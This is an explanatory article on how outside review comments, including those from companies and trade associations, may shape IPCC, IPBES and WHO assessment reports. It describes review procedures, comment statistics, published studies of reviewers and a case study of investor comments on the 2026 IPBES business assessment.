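# Review Comments and Industry Influence on Scientific Risk Reports

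## What are scientific risk reports, and why do they invite comments?

In a scientific risk report, appointed experts assess the published evidence on a danger so that governments can act on it. The experts usually do no new research. They judge how strong the existing studies are and explain what those studies support to ministers, negotiators and health officials who have no time to read thousands of papers. The body in charge sends drafts to people outside the author team and asks for review comments, which are written remarks, usually tied to a page and line, that the authors have to consider.

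Many of these comments come from specialists who have found an error. Others come from governments, campaign groups, and companies whose sales may depend on the findings. Researchers have tried to measure how much such comments change the final reports that governments read. This is hard to determine, partly because a changed sentence does not show who prompted the change.

### Three bodies and what they produce

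The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member countries. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its assessments, working in three groups that cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions (IPCC, 2024, *What is the IPCC?*). Governments agree on the outline at the start and approve the summary at the end. The reports underlie the UN climate negotiations and inform national policy. Their authors may describe the effects of policies but do not tell governments which to choose.

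The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments established in 2012, does a similar job for the loss of species and habitats. It had 153 member states in February 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), an account of that month's meeting in Manchester. Those states sit in a Plenary, which governs the platform, approves the summaries and accepts the chapters. The Plenary elects a scientific committee, the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which picks the authors. In its guide to producing assessments, IPBES sets a quota under which the panel should choose 80% of the experts from government nominations and 20% from those of organisations. Governments use the results in biodiversity policy. IPBES also writes for civil society and the private sector, and the assessment that governments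 approved in Manchester was about business.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency since 1948, by contrast publishes guidelines that tell readers what to do, such as which treatment to prefer or how much of a pollutant is too much. WHO staff plan a guideline and commission reviews of the evidence, outside experts agree on the recommendations, and the WHO's internal Guidelines Review Committee checks the methods before publication. Member states do not negotiate the wording. Health ministries use the guidelines to set clinical standards and public health rules, so a single number in a guideline can matter a good deal to a manufacturer.

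### Who may comment, and who approves

Expert review is a round of comments from people who register as having relevant knowledge. The IPCC deliberately sets a low bar, and explains in its fact sheet on expert reviewers (IPCC, 2024) that it accepts those who register unless they fail to show any relevant qualification. An oil company's geologist and a campaign group's economist can both register. The IPCC credits by name everyone who sends comments, but warns that having been a reviewer does not prove expertise elsewhere.

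Government review is a round of comments submitted in the name of member states. Under IPCC (2013) procedures, each government sends one integrated set of comments through a national contact office. *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments* (Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues, 2022) reports that some governments recruit reviewers in universities and public agencies and collate their comments, while many take no part.

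A public consultation invites comments from any person or organisation, including companies. WHO has held public consultations on some draft guidelines, including its 2014 draft on sugars. The IPCC and IPBES restrict their reviews to governments and experts, but because reviewers can declare their own expertise, these reviews can be almost as open as a public consultation. For example, when the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, advertised an IPBES review that ran from November 2025 to January 2026, its notice listed decision makers among the "qualified experts".

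In the IPCC, experts comment on a first-order draft, and then experts and governments comment on a second-order draft. Every major IPCC or IPBES report also has a Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials will read. Only governments approve this summary. Their delegates discuss it line by line until the participating countries agree, and the scientists who drafted it are there to keep the wording consistent with the chapters. In Manchester this took most of a week, and one disputed point was how much responsibility businesses bear for dealing with their effects on nature.

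The underlying chapters go through a lighter process, which the IPCC calls acceptance. Governments agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but they don't debate each line. After that, authors may make only editorial corrections and changes needed to make the chapters consistent with the summary, according to the IPCC's (2024) fact sheet on approval. Wording that governments settle on in the meeting can therefore, within limits, end up in the chapters. A company has no decision-making role in that negotiation, but it can send comments as an expert reviewer or persuade a government to take up its point.

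### Why authors ask for comments

The most obvious reason to invite comments is that authors make mistakes. A chapter team has to cover a field that no single member knows in full, and outsiders catch wrong numbers, overstated findings, and claims in one chapter that contradict another. In its fact sheet on review, the IPCC (2024) reports that hundreds of reviewers check its drafts for accuracy and completeness, and that the drafts of its Sixth Assessment received 206,478 comments. Many of these were probably trivial, but when Palutikof and her colleagues sorted the comments on four chapters of the Fifth Assessment by type, about half concerned the substance of the science (48% in the first round and 54% in the second). Only 13% and 10%, respectively, were minor, such as typing errors, praise, or requests for policy advice that the IPCC may not give.

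Reviewers also point out published papers that the authors missed, which the IPCC says happens often. Such omissions matter more than they would in an ordinary scientific paper, because the IPCC does no research of its own and its findings can only be as complete as its coverage of the literature. Palutikof and colleagues mention in passing, however, that reviewers may like to see their own papers cited.

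Inviting comments also helps a report gain acceptance from the people who have to use it, which accuracy alone would not achieve. The IPCC describes endorsement as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who write it. According to the IPCC's *Organization* page, governments that endorse a report acknowledge the authority of its scientific content. A government that has commented on two drafts, received written answers and agreed to every line of the summary will find it awkward to call the report biased at the next negotiation.

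The usual account comes from *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002), which examines when scientific assessments change what people do about global environmental problems. It concludes that this depends on whether the audience sees an assessment as credible, legitimate and salient. Credibility is the audience's belief that the science is sound. Legitimacy is its belief that the process was fair and took account of people with different interests and values. Salience, which others call relevance, is its belief that the assessment deals with a decision it faces, in time for that decision. IPBES has adopted nearly the same list. Its guide requires assessments to be credible, legitimate and relevant, and describes involving governments and other stakeholders in review as one way to achieve this.

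Two current disputes in the IPCC illustrate relevance and legitimacy. Governments failed at six meetings in a row to agree a timetable for the seventh round of reports, because they disagree about whether all three reports must be ready, and so relevant, for the global stocktake, a UN review of climate action that concludes in 2028. In the first week of December 2026 they settled a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The other dispute affects legitimacy. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC, and Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains that, as things stand, its government will have no say in the wording of the coming reports and so will have less reason to feel bound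 by them.

Because the three qualities depend on how an audience sees them, the same step can raise one and lower another. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can compromise scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make the findings irrelevant to policy. Involving companies poses a similar dilemma. They know things about their own products and processes that academics may not, and Palutikof and colleagues include business and industry among the groups whose participation affects how representative a review is. Manufacturers whose comments were considered may also be slower to attack the result. But a reader who learns that manufacturers sent hundreds of comments on a chapter about their product may trust the chapter less, even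 if the authors rejected all of them. Much of the argument over industry comments is about whether that distrust is justified.

### What counts as influence

Palutikof and colleagues judged that the comments contribute effectively to the chapters. They based this on the content of the comments, without tracing what chapter authors did with each one, and left the study of authors' written responses for another paper. Some of them had worked inside the process. Christopher Field, for example, had co-chaired the working group whose comments they analysed. Their finding that most comments could improve a chapter is useful, but it doesn't show which comments changed the text or why.

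A text can change after a comment because the comment was right. It can change because many people asked. Or the authors may have been going to change it anyway. An invented example shows how hard these are to tell apart. Suppose a draft report on pollinators contains the sentence "Pesticide P reduces the number of queens that bumblebee colonies produce." An association of pesticide manufacturers sends this comment:

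> Page 41, line 12: change "reduces" to "may reduce". Field studies disagree.

The final report has "may reduce", and the authors' published response is "Accepted. Text revised."

Perhaps the association was right. There may be eight field studies, four of which found no effect, and the authors may have relied too heavily on laboratory work without anyone else noticing. In that case the comment improved the report, and the association's commercial motive does not make the new sentence less accurate.

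But if eleven of twelve field studies found fewer queens, and the twelfth was too small to detect anything, adding "may" makes the report understate the evidence. Authors who are behind schedule might still add it because forty member companies sent the same request and the concession seems minor.

Or perhaps an author had softened the verb a week before the comments arrived, after rereading the field studies. In that case, the association's comments did not cause the change, even if it tells its members otherwise.

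The draft, the comment, the response and the final sentence are identical in all three stories. The stories differ in what would have happened without the comment, so a definition of influence has to take that into account. Influence is a change in the final text that would not have happened without the actor's effort, whether or not the change made the text more accurate. The association's influence corrected the text in the first story and distorted it in the second, and the association had no influence in the third.

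An actor's influence on a report is the difference between the final text and the text that would have appeared if the actor had done nothing. Anyone can compare the draft with the final text once a body publishes its drafts, as the IPCC does, but the text that would have appeared without the actor does not exist. Studies that compare the draft with the final text therefore use the draft as a stand-in for it. This overstates influence when the authors were about to make the change themselves, and understates it when a comment prevents a change. If a conservation group had asked the authors to write "halves" instead of "reduces", and the manufacturers had persuaded them by letter not to, the draft and final text would match exactly despite the manufacturers' influence.

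If forty companies send the same request and thirty-nine would have been enough, no single company made the difference, though the forty together did, so it makes sense to assess the influence of coordinated comments for the group as a whole. Comment volume, the number of comments that one actor or group sends, should also be kept separate from influence, since a thousand comments may achieve nothing and one may lead to a rewritten paragraph. Controversial topics often draw more comments. Geo-engineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, was a side topic in one chapter of the Fifth Assessment, yet Palutikof and colleagues report that a page and a half on it drew 53 comments in the first round, against a chapter average of 10 per page. These counts show where reviewers focused, but not whether the authors changed the text in response.

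The fairest way to tell whether a comment corrected or distorted a report is to compare the report with the evidence its authors could have used when they finished it. The IPCC, for example, sets a cut-off date for the literature it assesses. If research published five years later shows that Pesticide P is harmless after all, the authors who gave in to forty letters still misdescribed what was known at the time. Specialists will sometimes disagree about what the evidence supported, and a researcher may then be able to show that a comment had influence but not whether it corrected or distorted the report.

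Researchers can't observe what a report would have said without the comments, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Author responses help, because a response that cites a study as the reason for a change is some evidence that the study persuaded the authors. They are weak evidence about pressure, since few authors would admit to accepting a change because many people requested it. Where possible, it is better to compare responses to the same request from one sender and from many, or to similar requests from a company and a university. Even then, the comments may differ in quality as well as origin, since a company that can afford to send many comments can usually also afford to write good ones.

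## How does the IPCC handle review comments, and who sends them?

The IPCC publishes the drafts of its reports along with every formal review comment and the authors' answer to it. Edwards, who was a lead author of the Sixth Assessment's volume on physical science, writes in *Peer Review* that this practice began with the Fourth Assessment of 2007, and he calls the process the most open in the history of science. These files are the obvious source of the indirect evidence of influence that researchers need, but few researchers have examined them closely.

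### One comment, from registration to publication

Suppose an engineer at a cement trade association wants to comment on the IPCC's special report on cities, due in March 2027. (The dates and rules in this example are real.) She believes one chapter uses an old, unflattering figure for the emissions from making concrete.

Registration to review the first-order draft of the IPCC's *Special Report on Climate Change and Cities* opened in September 2025. On the registration form for the second-order draft, applicants pick the sections that interest them, list up to five publications and declare that they have relevant expertise. The technical support unit, the staff office that manages the report, then emails each applicant a personal username and password. The scientists who lead a working group have some freedom to screen applicants more strictly, but Palutikof and colleagues knew of nobody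 rejected for a thin publication record.

The engineer has to agree not to cite, quote or distribute the draft before she can open it. The IPCC explains that drafts are unfinished and may contain errors. Read strictly, the agreement also bars her from passing the text to the association's member companies, though each company could register its own reviewer.

Before formal review, an IPCC draft goes through an informal round of comments. Chapter teams write a rough "zero-order draft", full of placeholders, and comment on it themselves. Invited outside experts may see it too. For the impacts volume of the Seventh Assessment, invited experts had from 23 February to 2 April 2026 to respond, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). The IPCC commits to publishing comments and responses only from the formal rounds.

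The engineer has eight weeks, from 17 October to 12 December 2025. She must write in English. She can comment on a single line or a whole chapter, and she will do best if she proposes specific wording and backs it with a full citation. That, at least, is what the IPCC's *WGI First Order Draft Mini Guide for the Expert Reviewers* (2026) recommends to people reviewing the new physical science volume. Reviewers of that draft need not report typing errors, since professional copy-editors will deal with those later. The guide also encourages people to join at this first stage, because they have more chance to shape the report then than later. The engineer writes:

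> Page 34, line 8: this figure for concrete dates from 2011. Please use the lower one in the 2024 survey of sixty plants (full reference below).

When the review round closes, the support unit collates the comments into a spreadsheet and returns it to the chapter authors with a name against each entry, so they can see, for example, that a comment came from a cement association. Edwards suspects that chapter teams may give more weight to comments from senior scientists and IPCC veterans, and often there is no principled way to separate prestige from expertise. He also recalls that reviewers with no scientific affiliation occasionally caught significant errors. Neither he nor Palutikof and her colleagues tried to determine whether authors discount comments from industry or defer to them on technical points.

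By the time the spreadsheet of comments arrives, the authors have already revised the chapter. In the physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment, Edwards reports, the support unit took about four months to format the first draft, send it out for its eight weeks of review and compile the results, and the authors kept rewriting throughout. They then had to work with the comments, the old formatted draft and the new working text side by side, which he found tedious and confusing. An author may therefore have replaced the 2011 figure before reading the engineer's request, like the author in the pesticide example who had already softened the verb. If Edwards's experience is typical, this must happen often.

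The authors must still answer the engineer, because they have to respond in writing to every comment, stating what they changed or why they changed nothing. Edwards lists the usual grounds for rejection: the comment is out of scope (promoting a policy, for example), it lacks support in the peer-reviewed literature, or it comes with no evidence. If the survey of sixty plants is an internal industry document, the authors can easily justify rejecting the comment. Near the end of work on Edwards's volume, the support unit rechecked both review rounds and made chapter authors answer any comments they had missed or put off.

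For the cities report, this work began in Oslo in January 2026, when more than 100 authors met to discuss the comments. The chapters' review editors joined them, according to the IPCC's *Third Lead Author Meeting for the Special Report on Climate Change* (2026). Every chapter has at least two of these editors. They check that the authors have properly considered each substantive comment, advise them on contentious points, and make sure the text reflects genuine controversies. The IPCC created the role in 1999, three years after critics accused it of corrupting peer review by changing a chapter after the final meeting. Edwards considers the accusation false, but the rules at the time did not make clear when review ended.

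How well the check works depends on how diligent the review editors are. Edwards writes that one of the three review editors on his chapter was exceptionally diligent and the other two were less so. He doesn't blame them much, because they had day jobs and the 100,000-word chapter had thousands of comments to evaluate.

The engineer is automatically registered for the second round, which ran from 8 May to 3 July 2026. She could check page 34 to see whether the figure had changed, but she could not find out why. The IPCC releases author responses only once the report is out, so she will wait at least fifteen months for an explanation. Reviewers of the Sixth Assessment's impacts volume waited longer. Their first round closed on 13 December 2019, and governments were still commenting on the final draft in November 2021, according to the IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working Group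 II contribution*.

### Which drafts do governments see?

Governments receive the first-order draft, but only for information. In its letter announcing the first draft of the new physical science volume, the IPCC (2026) reminded them that having access to the text does not count as taking part in the review. A civil servant who wants to comment at that stage has to register as an expert.

Experts and governments both review the second-order draft, which comes with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. The final draft goes only to governments, who send written comments on the summary before the approval meeting. Experts and governments each have two chances to comment, but one of the governments' chances comes after the experts have finished. The short Synthesis Report that closes each assessment instead has a single joint round for experts and governments, after which governments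 review the final version.

### How many comments arrive

In the Fifth Assessment, Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, received 19,598 comments on its first-order draft from 563 experts, an average of about 35 each. Its second-order draft received 28,544 comments from 452 experts and 33 governments, about one in six of the IPCC's member governments.

The Sixth Assessment produced these numbers:

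| Round | Who comments | Working Group I (physical science) | Working Group II (impacts) | Working Group III (cutting emissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order draft | Experts | 23,462 | 16,348 | 21,703 |
| Second-order draft | Experts and governments | 51,387 | 40,293 | 32,555 |
| Final draft, summary only | Governments | 3,158 | 5,777 | 4,954 |
| Total | | 78,007 | 62,418 | 59,212 |

Another 6,841 comments on the Synthesis Report bring the total to the 206,478 mentioned earlier. The IPCC's second-round figures combine expert and government comments, so the table cannot show how many comments governments sent on the chapters.

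Working Group II received 18% more comments on its first two drafts than in the previous assessment. First-round comments fell by more than 3,000, so all of the increase came in the second round.

The Seventh Assessment cycle has started with a much larger increase. The first draft of the cities report drew 32,278 comments, almost twice as many as the first draft of the entire impacts volume in the previous cycle, even though the cities report has only five chapters. Of the 4,456 people who registered, 1,365 sent comments. Before and during the review, governments, UN bodies, charities and city networks held sixteen webinars to recruit and prepare reviewers, with separate sessions for groups such as health professionals, lawyers and finance experts. The webinars probably explain part of the increase, though the IPCC has not tried to measure their effect.

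Three more review rounds have followed in 2026. One covered a methodology report on short-lived climate forcers (pollutants such as soot that affect the climate but soon leave the air). It ran from 5 January to 27 February, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Global call for experts*. The other two covered the second draft of the cities report and the first draft of the physical science volume, whose review ended on 2 October. Comment counts for those two do not seem to be public yet.

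Answering this many comments is a lot of work for volunteers. Edwards's volume had 234 lead authors, about 30% of them new to the IPCC, and its first two drafts drew nearly 75,000 comments, or about 320 per lead author. Many of the comments cited papers that the authors had not read and had to find. The cities report, with somewhat more than 100 authors, received roughly 300 comments per author in its first round alone. Edwards says the review greatly improved his chapter and widened its evidence base, but competed for time with assessing the literature and writing the text.

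### What the InterAcademy Council changed

In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, reported on how the IPCC worked. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair had requested the review after critics found errors in the Fourth Assessment and someone leaked climate scientists' private emails in the "Climategate" affair. According to Edwards, the council judged the peer review process essentially sound. But it noted that comments had more than doubled, to over 90,000 for the Fourth Assessment, and concluded that authors short of time might not give some of them enough attention.

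The council made recommendations on how authors should treat comments and how review editors should oversee them. Palutikof and colleagues write that these recommendations have shaped how later assessments are run. Edwards says that the IPCC adopted them, and that the worry about attention matches his own experience a decade later. The Sixth Assessment still received more than twice as many comments as the total that had concerned the council.

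### Who the reviewers are

Palutikof and her colleagues carried out the most detailed published analysis of who comments and on what. They used public files: the annexes of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, which list reviewers by country, and Working Group II's draft chapters and comment spreadsheets. From the Working Group II files, they examined four chapters more closely, covering food, adaptation planning, Central and South America, and a synthesis of emerging risks.

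At least 80% of reviewers came from developed countries in every volume whose annexes list reviewers separately. In the Fifth Assessment, the share was 87% for the physical science volume and 83% for the volume on cutting emissions. The impacts volume of that assessment is excluded because its annex mixes reviewers with contributing authors. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia supplied about half the reviewers in the first two working groups and about a third in the other one. Participation from China and India grew between the two assessments, but most developing countries had a handful of reviewers each.

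Counting reviewers can give a different picture from counting comments. In the four Fourth Assessment chapters most similar to the Fifth Assessment chapters that Palutikof's team studied, developed countries sent 65% of the comments. Their share was 24% for the first draft of the chapter on Latin America, where regional specialists had the most to contribute.

Personal recruitment seems to matter a good deal. When a Dutch scientist co-chaired Working Group III, 61 of its reviewers were Dutch. In the next assessment, the co-chair was German, and the number of Dutch reviewers fell to 21 while the number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77. Palutikof and colleagues think that personal contacts and local publicity brought these reviewers in. If so, the mix of reviewers depends partly on who recruits them, which would apply to a trade association as much as to a national research community.

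Technical support staff sent about a quarter of the comments on the four Fifth Assessment chapters. The first draft of the Central and South America chapter received only 391 comments, almost half of them from staff, and Palutikof's team doubted that its review would have been adequate without the staff comments. Practice varies between working groups, and in some the staff do not comment on the science. Where they do, the total number of comments overstates how much outside scrutiny a chapter received.

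### Where in a chapter, and about what

The team divided the pages of every Working Group II chapter in both assessments into twenty equal blocks and counted the comments on each. On average, the first quarter of a chapter drew 35% of its comments, the first half 61%, and the first three-quarters 82%. Removing the executive summaries, which are widely read, hardly changed the pattern. The team assigned any comment that spanned several blocks to the earliest one, which will have slightly exaggerated the share of comments on early pages.

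This bias is moderate, but it leaves some passages thinly checked. The researchers looked at 75 of the most and least commented pages in the closely studied chapters. Some of the least commented pages were introductions or long tables, which needed few comments, while others covered specialised topics that few reviewers were competent to judge. The page on geo-engineering was among the most commented. A company that comments on a specialised page near the end of a chapter may be the only outsider to do so, and its claim could then reach the authors unchallenged.

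For the last part of the analysis, two people sorted the comments on the four Fifth Assessment chapters by subject. They began with ten categories but disagreed too often, so they merged them into five: science, references, policy, style and minor points. The first three made up about 70% of the total, and the team based its favourable judgement of the comments on this figure.

The figure is weaker support than it looks, because the categories describe what a comment is about, regardless of whether it is right. The "science" category includes any comment that questions a statement on scientific grounds, whether or not the objection is sound. A request to change "will" to "may" in a statement about what climate change will do counts as "policy". So the association that wanted "reduces" changed to "may reduce" would have added to the useful 70% even if eleven of twelve field studies had contradicted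 it. Palutikof and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess how insightful the comments were, and without the authors' responses to the comments they could not tell whether some senders were more successful than others.

A study that Edwards cites, by Hansson and colleagues (2021), gives a little evidence on how authors respond to comments. It examined the review of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Many reviewers were uneasy that the draft presented bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, as a workable way to remove carbon on a huge scale. The IPCC authors kept that framing. They deflected the criticism partly by replying that the IPCC may not prescribe policy, a reply that Edwards admits to having sometimes used himself. Authors can evidently resist many comments that challenge how they have framed an issue, though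 they may be more willing to change a number or a verb.

### The early-career groups

*Engagement of early career researchers in collaborative assessments of IPCC reports* (2024) describes six group reviews of IPCC drafts that the Association of Polar Early Career Scientists and several partner networks organised between 2018 and 2021. The organisers advertised for students and young researchers, accepted 50–60% of applicants, and trained them with a written guide and a webinar prepared with IPCC staff. Each participant reviewed assigned sections. The organisers then merged the comments, removed duplicates and unsuitable ones, and submitted the rest to the IPCC for the group.

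More than 600 people from over 70 countries wrote 14,532 comments in this way, and the organisers sent on about 12,000 of them. On the first draft of the special report on oceans and ice, the groups supplied 17% of all comments, averaging about 32 per person against 26 for other reviewers. On the first draft of the Sixth Assessment's physical science volume, they sent 2,688 comments, or about 11% of the total. Their share fell to about 4% on the second draft because the total number of comments more than doubled.

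The organisers classed 36% of the comments they sorted as substantive, meaning they pointed out errors, missing content or better references. About half were editorial. PhD students' comments were as likely to be substantive as those from postdoctoral researchers and faculty. The 36% is well below the 70% that Palutikof's team found, but the two groups defined their categories differently, and the organisers were assessing their own volunteers' comments.

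The study also cannot show whether the comments had any influence, because it draws on application forms, comments and participants' feedback and leaves out the authors' responses. But it shows that a few dozen organisers with mailing lists and a training session can produce a tenth of the comments on a major draft. The early-career networks did this openly and removed their own duplicates before submitting. The procedure would not prevent an industry federation from organising its members in the same way, whether or not it removed duplicates.

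### How many reviewers come from industry?

There seems to be no published count of industry reviewers for any IPCC report, but companies do take part. The IPCC (2022) lists expert reviewers and their employers at the back of the Sixth Assessment volume on cutting emissions. Reviewers with surnames beginning with A, B or C include people from Saudi Aramco, Boeing, the Russian aluminium producer Rusal, and the solar companies SunPower and Trinasolar. This group also includes two people from the World Nuclear Association and one each from the Japan Cement Association, the Portland Cement Association and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose entry also names Toyota. Academics and officials are much more numerous on the list, which also includes staff of campaign groups such as WWF.

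The list of reviewers has limited value as evidence. Someone who sent one comment gets the same entry as someone who sent five hundred. Some reviewers give a consultancy as their employer, and the list does not name the consultancy's clients. Others give no employer or call themselves independent.

The annexes that Palutikof and colleagues sorted by country could not have shown which types of institution sent comments. But the comment spreadsheets they worked with record each reviewer's institution, so a researcher could label the institutions by type and count the comments from each. The researcher could also use the author responses to compare how often authors accepted requests from companies and from universities. Except for consultants and people who call themselves independent, this would be easier than the team's sorting by country, because the spreadsheets don't give experts' countries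 and the team had to work those out from the institutions.

Palutikof's team makes one remark about the private sector, saying that its employees, like academics in developing countries, would probably have to review in their spare time, while Western academics can review during paid hours. That may be true of an engineer who is curious about climate science, but it is less plausible for someone whose job at a trade association is to follow regulation and the reports behind it.

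## How does IPBES handle comments and business participation?

The Business and Biodiversity Assessment, which governments approved in Manchester in February 2026, covers how companies depend on nature, how they damage it, and how they can measure both. Companies were among its intended readers, some of their employees helped write it, and an investor network published the comments it sent on the draft. Business influence should be easier to see here than in any other IPBES text, but most of the documents needed to trace it are not public.

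### A single round of review

IPBES normally reviews its drafts in the same three rounds as the IPCC. The business assessment instead followed a "fast track", which took a little over two years rather than the usual four and included only one external review. IPBES uses that term for a round in which experts and governments comment at the same time. The first drafts of the chapters and the summary were both open for comment from 24 July to 17 September 2024. Experts who missed those eight weeks could not comment later, and those who did comment could not check a later draft to see whether the authors had taken their comments into account.

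Governments had several more opportunities to comment. IPBES (2024) announced an extra government review of the summary for the following spring. Governments could also send written comments shortly before the approval meeting, but according to the IPBES guide, these help the authors prepare and do not lead to a new draft. Governments then negotiated the text line by line. In Manchester, they also gave themselves an additional review of the chapters and summaries of the next two fast-track assessments.

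The 2024 review was as open as the later IPBES review that counted decision makers as experts. IPBES also invited practitioners, so a sustainability manager at a mining company would qualify. Reviewers had to open an account on the IPBES website and register for the review. IPBES then emailed them confidential access to the draft summary, six chapters and a glossary, and they uploaded their comments in English on an Excel template. The IPCC requests a list of publications on its registration form, but IPBES's instructions include no such request.

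Besides inviting written comments, IPBES holds dialogue workshops where Indigenous Peoples and local communities can discuss a draft with its authors, since many people in these communities would not send comments by spreadsheet. Its current work plan has no equivalent workshops for companies, but the private sector can attend its general stakeholder events.

For this assessment, outsiders could also comment before there was a draft. In November and December 2021, governments and experts had six weeks to review the scoping report, which sets out the questions and chapters of an assessment. According to IPBES's *Overview of the process followed for the preparation of the scoping report* (2022), reviewers wanted a clearer definition of the audience, more attention to businesses of different sizes, and more practical relevance for business. IPBES revised the scoping report accordingly but did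 not say who had asked for what, so the call for practical relevance could have come from companies or from conservation groups that wanted companies to use the assessment. A comment at this stage can affect what the authors write about for years, whereas a comment on a draft usually affects a sentence or a paragraph.

### What happens to the comments

The authors answer each comment in writing, and IPBES posts the comments and answers on its website once an assessment is complete. In the file for the first chapter of an earlier assessment, on the values of nature, each row lists the reviewer's name, country of residence and affiliation, whether the reviewer represents a government, the page and line, the comment, and the answer. The IPCC's files omit experts' countries.

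The answers vary widely in quality. One reviewer, listed only as "Interprofessionnelle" (a term French sector-wide trade bodies use for themselves), objected that the draft treated nature as a social construct. The authors agreed that the wording was wrong and explained what they had changed. A reviewer from a consultancy asked why IPBES paid so much attention to pollination and so little to natural pest control, and was told that this was out of scope. Several others received the reply "Apologies, we do not understand the comment."

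In many answers, the authors say only that they have since deleted the text. These answers make influence hard to measure, because the authors may have deleted the passage for an unrelated reason. A researcher who counted every such answer as a success for the reviewer would overstate the effect of comments, perhaps badly.

No published study seems to have examined what business comments have changed in any IPBES text. The comment files for completed assessments would allow the same comparison of companies and universities as the IPCC's spreadsheets.

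The file of review comments for the business assessment does not seem to be public yet. At the closing session in Manchester, Steve Polasky, an economist who co-chaired the assessment, spoke of answering over 6,000 comments from a wide spectrum of reviewers. IPBES has not published a breakdown of the comments by origin. Carbon Brief counts 79 experts on the assessment, or about 76 comments each, a quarter of the number per author on the IPCC's cities report after its first review round. A company that sent 300 comments would have supplied nearly 5% of the total.

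### What the investors asked for

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) is a network of investors who commit to taking environmental and social issues into account. It published its comments on the draft summary online as *External Review of the IPBES Business and Biodiversity Assessment* (2024). The comments fill about three pages, and each refers to a specific page and line.

The draft was confidential, so the comparison has to rely on what PRI quoted or described. The text that governments approved is IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment of the impact and dependence* (2026).

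PRI objected to a passage on the mitigation hierarchy, which requires developers to avoid harm to nature, then minimise it, restore what was damaged, and finally offset whatever is left. The draft presented the hierarchy as a way to achieve positive outcomes for biodiversity. PRI pointed out that it only requires no net loss, and asked the authors either to explain how it could produce a gain or to refer to the conservation hierarchy instead.

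The approved key message still lists the hierarchy among actions that "deliver positive outcomes". A longer passage further down is less optimistic. It says the aim is no net loss and "preferably" a net gain, and that very few operations have achieved even no net loss. This evidence supports PRI's comment. The comment may have partly succeeded if the longer passage was new, but it probably achieved nothing if the passage was already in the draft.

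Another request was closer to PRI's own interests. PRI wanted more on stewardship, the ways investors use their shareholdings to influence companies. It also wanted the summary to call for regulators to explain how investors can act together without breaking competition law. In the approved text, a paragraph on financial institutions covers stewardship, including engagement with clients, voting and divestment, but does not mention competition law. The request on competition law would have helped PRI's members directly, and it was also a policy recommendation, which authors can easily turn down as outside their remit.

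In a third comment, PRI called the word "enough" in Key Message 7 misleading, because current ways of measuring impacts can drive some action but need better data. The approved message does not contain the word, and it states that available methods do not always meet the necessary criteria. PRI appears to have succeeded, but other reviewers may have made the same point, the authors may have rewritten the message anyway, and the governments had two further chances to change it.

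The final text only partly matches PRI's requests, and the matches don't show that PRI influenced it. The comments do show that businesses have differing interests. PRI complained that one list of actions singled out financial institutions for disclosure, and argued that other companies have to disclose first. Investors want data on nature that the companies they invest in would have to pay to collect, so a mining federation might well have asked for the opposite.

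PRI also welcomed a passage about working with trade associations and making political engagement public, which a trade association might not have done. According to the second key message of the approved summary, companies and trade associations with something to gain often lobby for the large subsidies that pay for damage to nature. Any request from a trade association to remove that claim was therefore unsuccessful.

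### Five days in Manchester

A working group of government delegates spent five days on the summary, starting on Tuesday 3 February 2026, with evening sessions and smaller groups for the figures and the worst disagreements. They finished at 11:59 p.m. on Saturday, according to The Biodiversity Consultancy's *The IPBES Assessment* (2026). The full Plenary approved the summary and accepted the chapters the next day without further comment.

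More than 1,680 people had registered to attend in person. Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *At the interface of science and policy* (2026), a participant's account, describes a huge converted railway station full of delegates working on the wording of one document, and a colleague who whispered, "It's bonkers." *IPBES12 report* (2026), from observers for the European Association of Environmental and Resource Economists, records that people found the live revision of text slow and at times inefficient, but necessary for agreement. It also praises the document's authors, who were there throughout, for their skill in handling ideological differences.

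Much of the argument was about how directly to blame particular industries. Some countries wanted the summary to show how much environmentally harmful subsidy and investment goes to specific sectors, which others strongly opposed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The approved summary gives only the overall amount with direct negative impacts on nature, which was $7.3 trillion in 2023, about two-thirds of it private. It mentions "considerable differences between business sectors", and a footnote cites the underlying chapter and a UN report for the figures. Another paragraph does name the sectors with relatively high direct impacts, including agriculture, mining and construction.

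The negotiators reached a similar compromise on responsibility. Key Message 4 states that all businesses have a responsibility to address their impacts, but that the level of each one's responsibility is "a societal decision". A footnote ties that decision to globally agreed goals and to national policy and law. A company in a country with weak laws could read this as reducing its responsibility. The unedited text also has a stray closing square bracket in a sentence about responsibility being unevenly shared. Negotiators put square brackets around wording they have not yet agreed, and this one was evidently left in by mistake.

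Published accounts attribute these changes to governments rather than companies. Governments have reasons to protect their farmers, energy producers and subsidy budgets. Companies could attend as observers, and some took part in a day of stakeholder events before the meeting. Delegates also had an open reason to consider business readers, since a report meant to change what companies do has to be one that they will read. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes delegates as searching for language "palatable to boardrooms and government officials alike".

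### Company employees as authors

Some companies could take part without sending comments because their staff were on the author team. The experts IPBES originally selected for the business assessment included lead authors from BP, TotalEnergies, Solvay, Crédit Agricole, Tata Steel and Petronas. Two coordinating lead authors, who run chapters, came from Lloyds Banking Group and the asset manager Robeco. The team changed somewhat afterwards, but the published record of the fifth chapter, *Businesses as key actors in transformative change* (2026), still lists Solvay among the affiliations.

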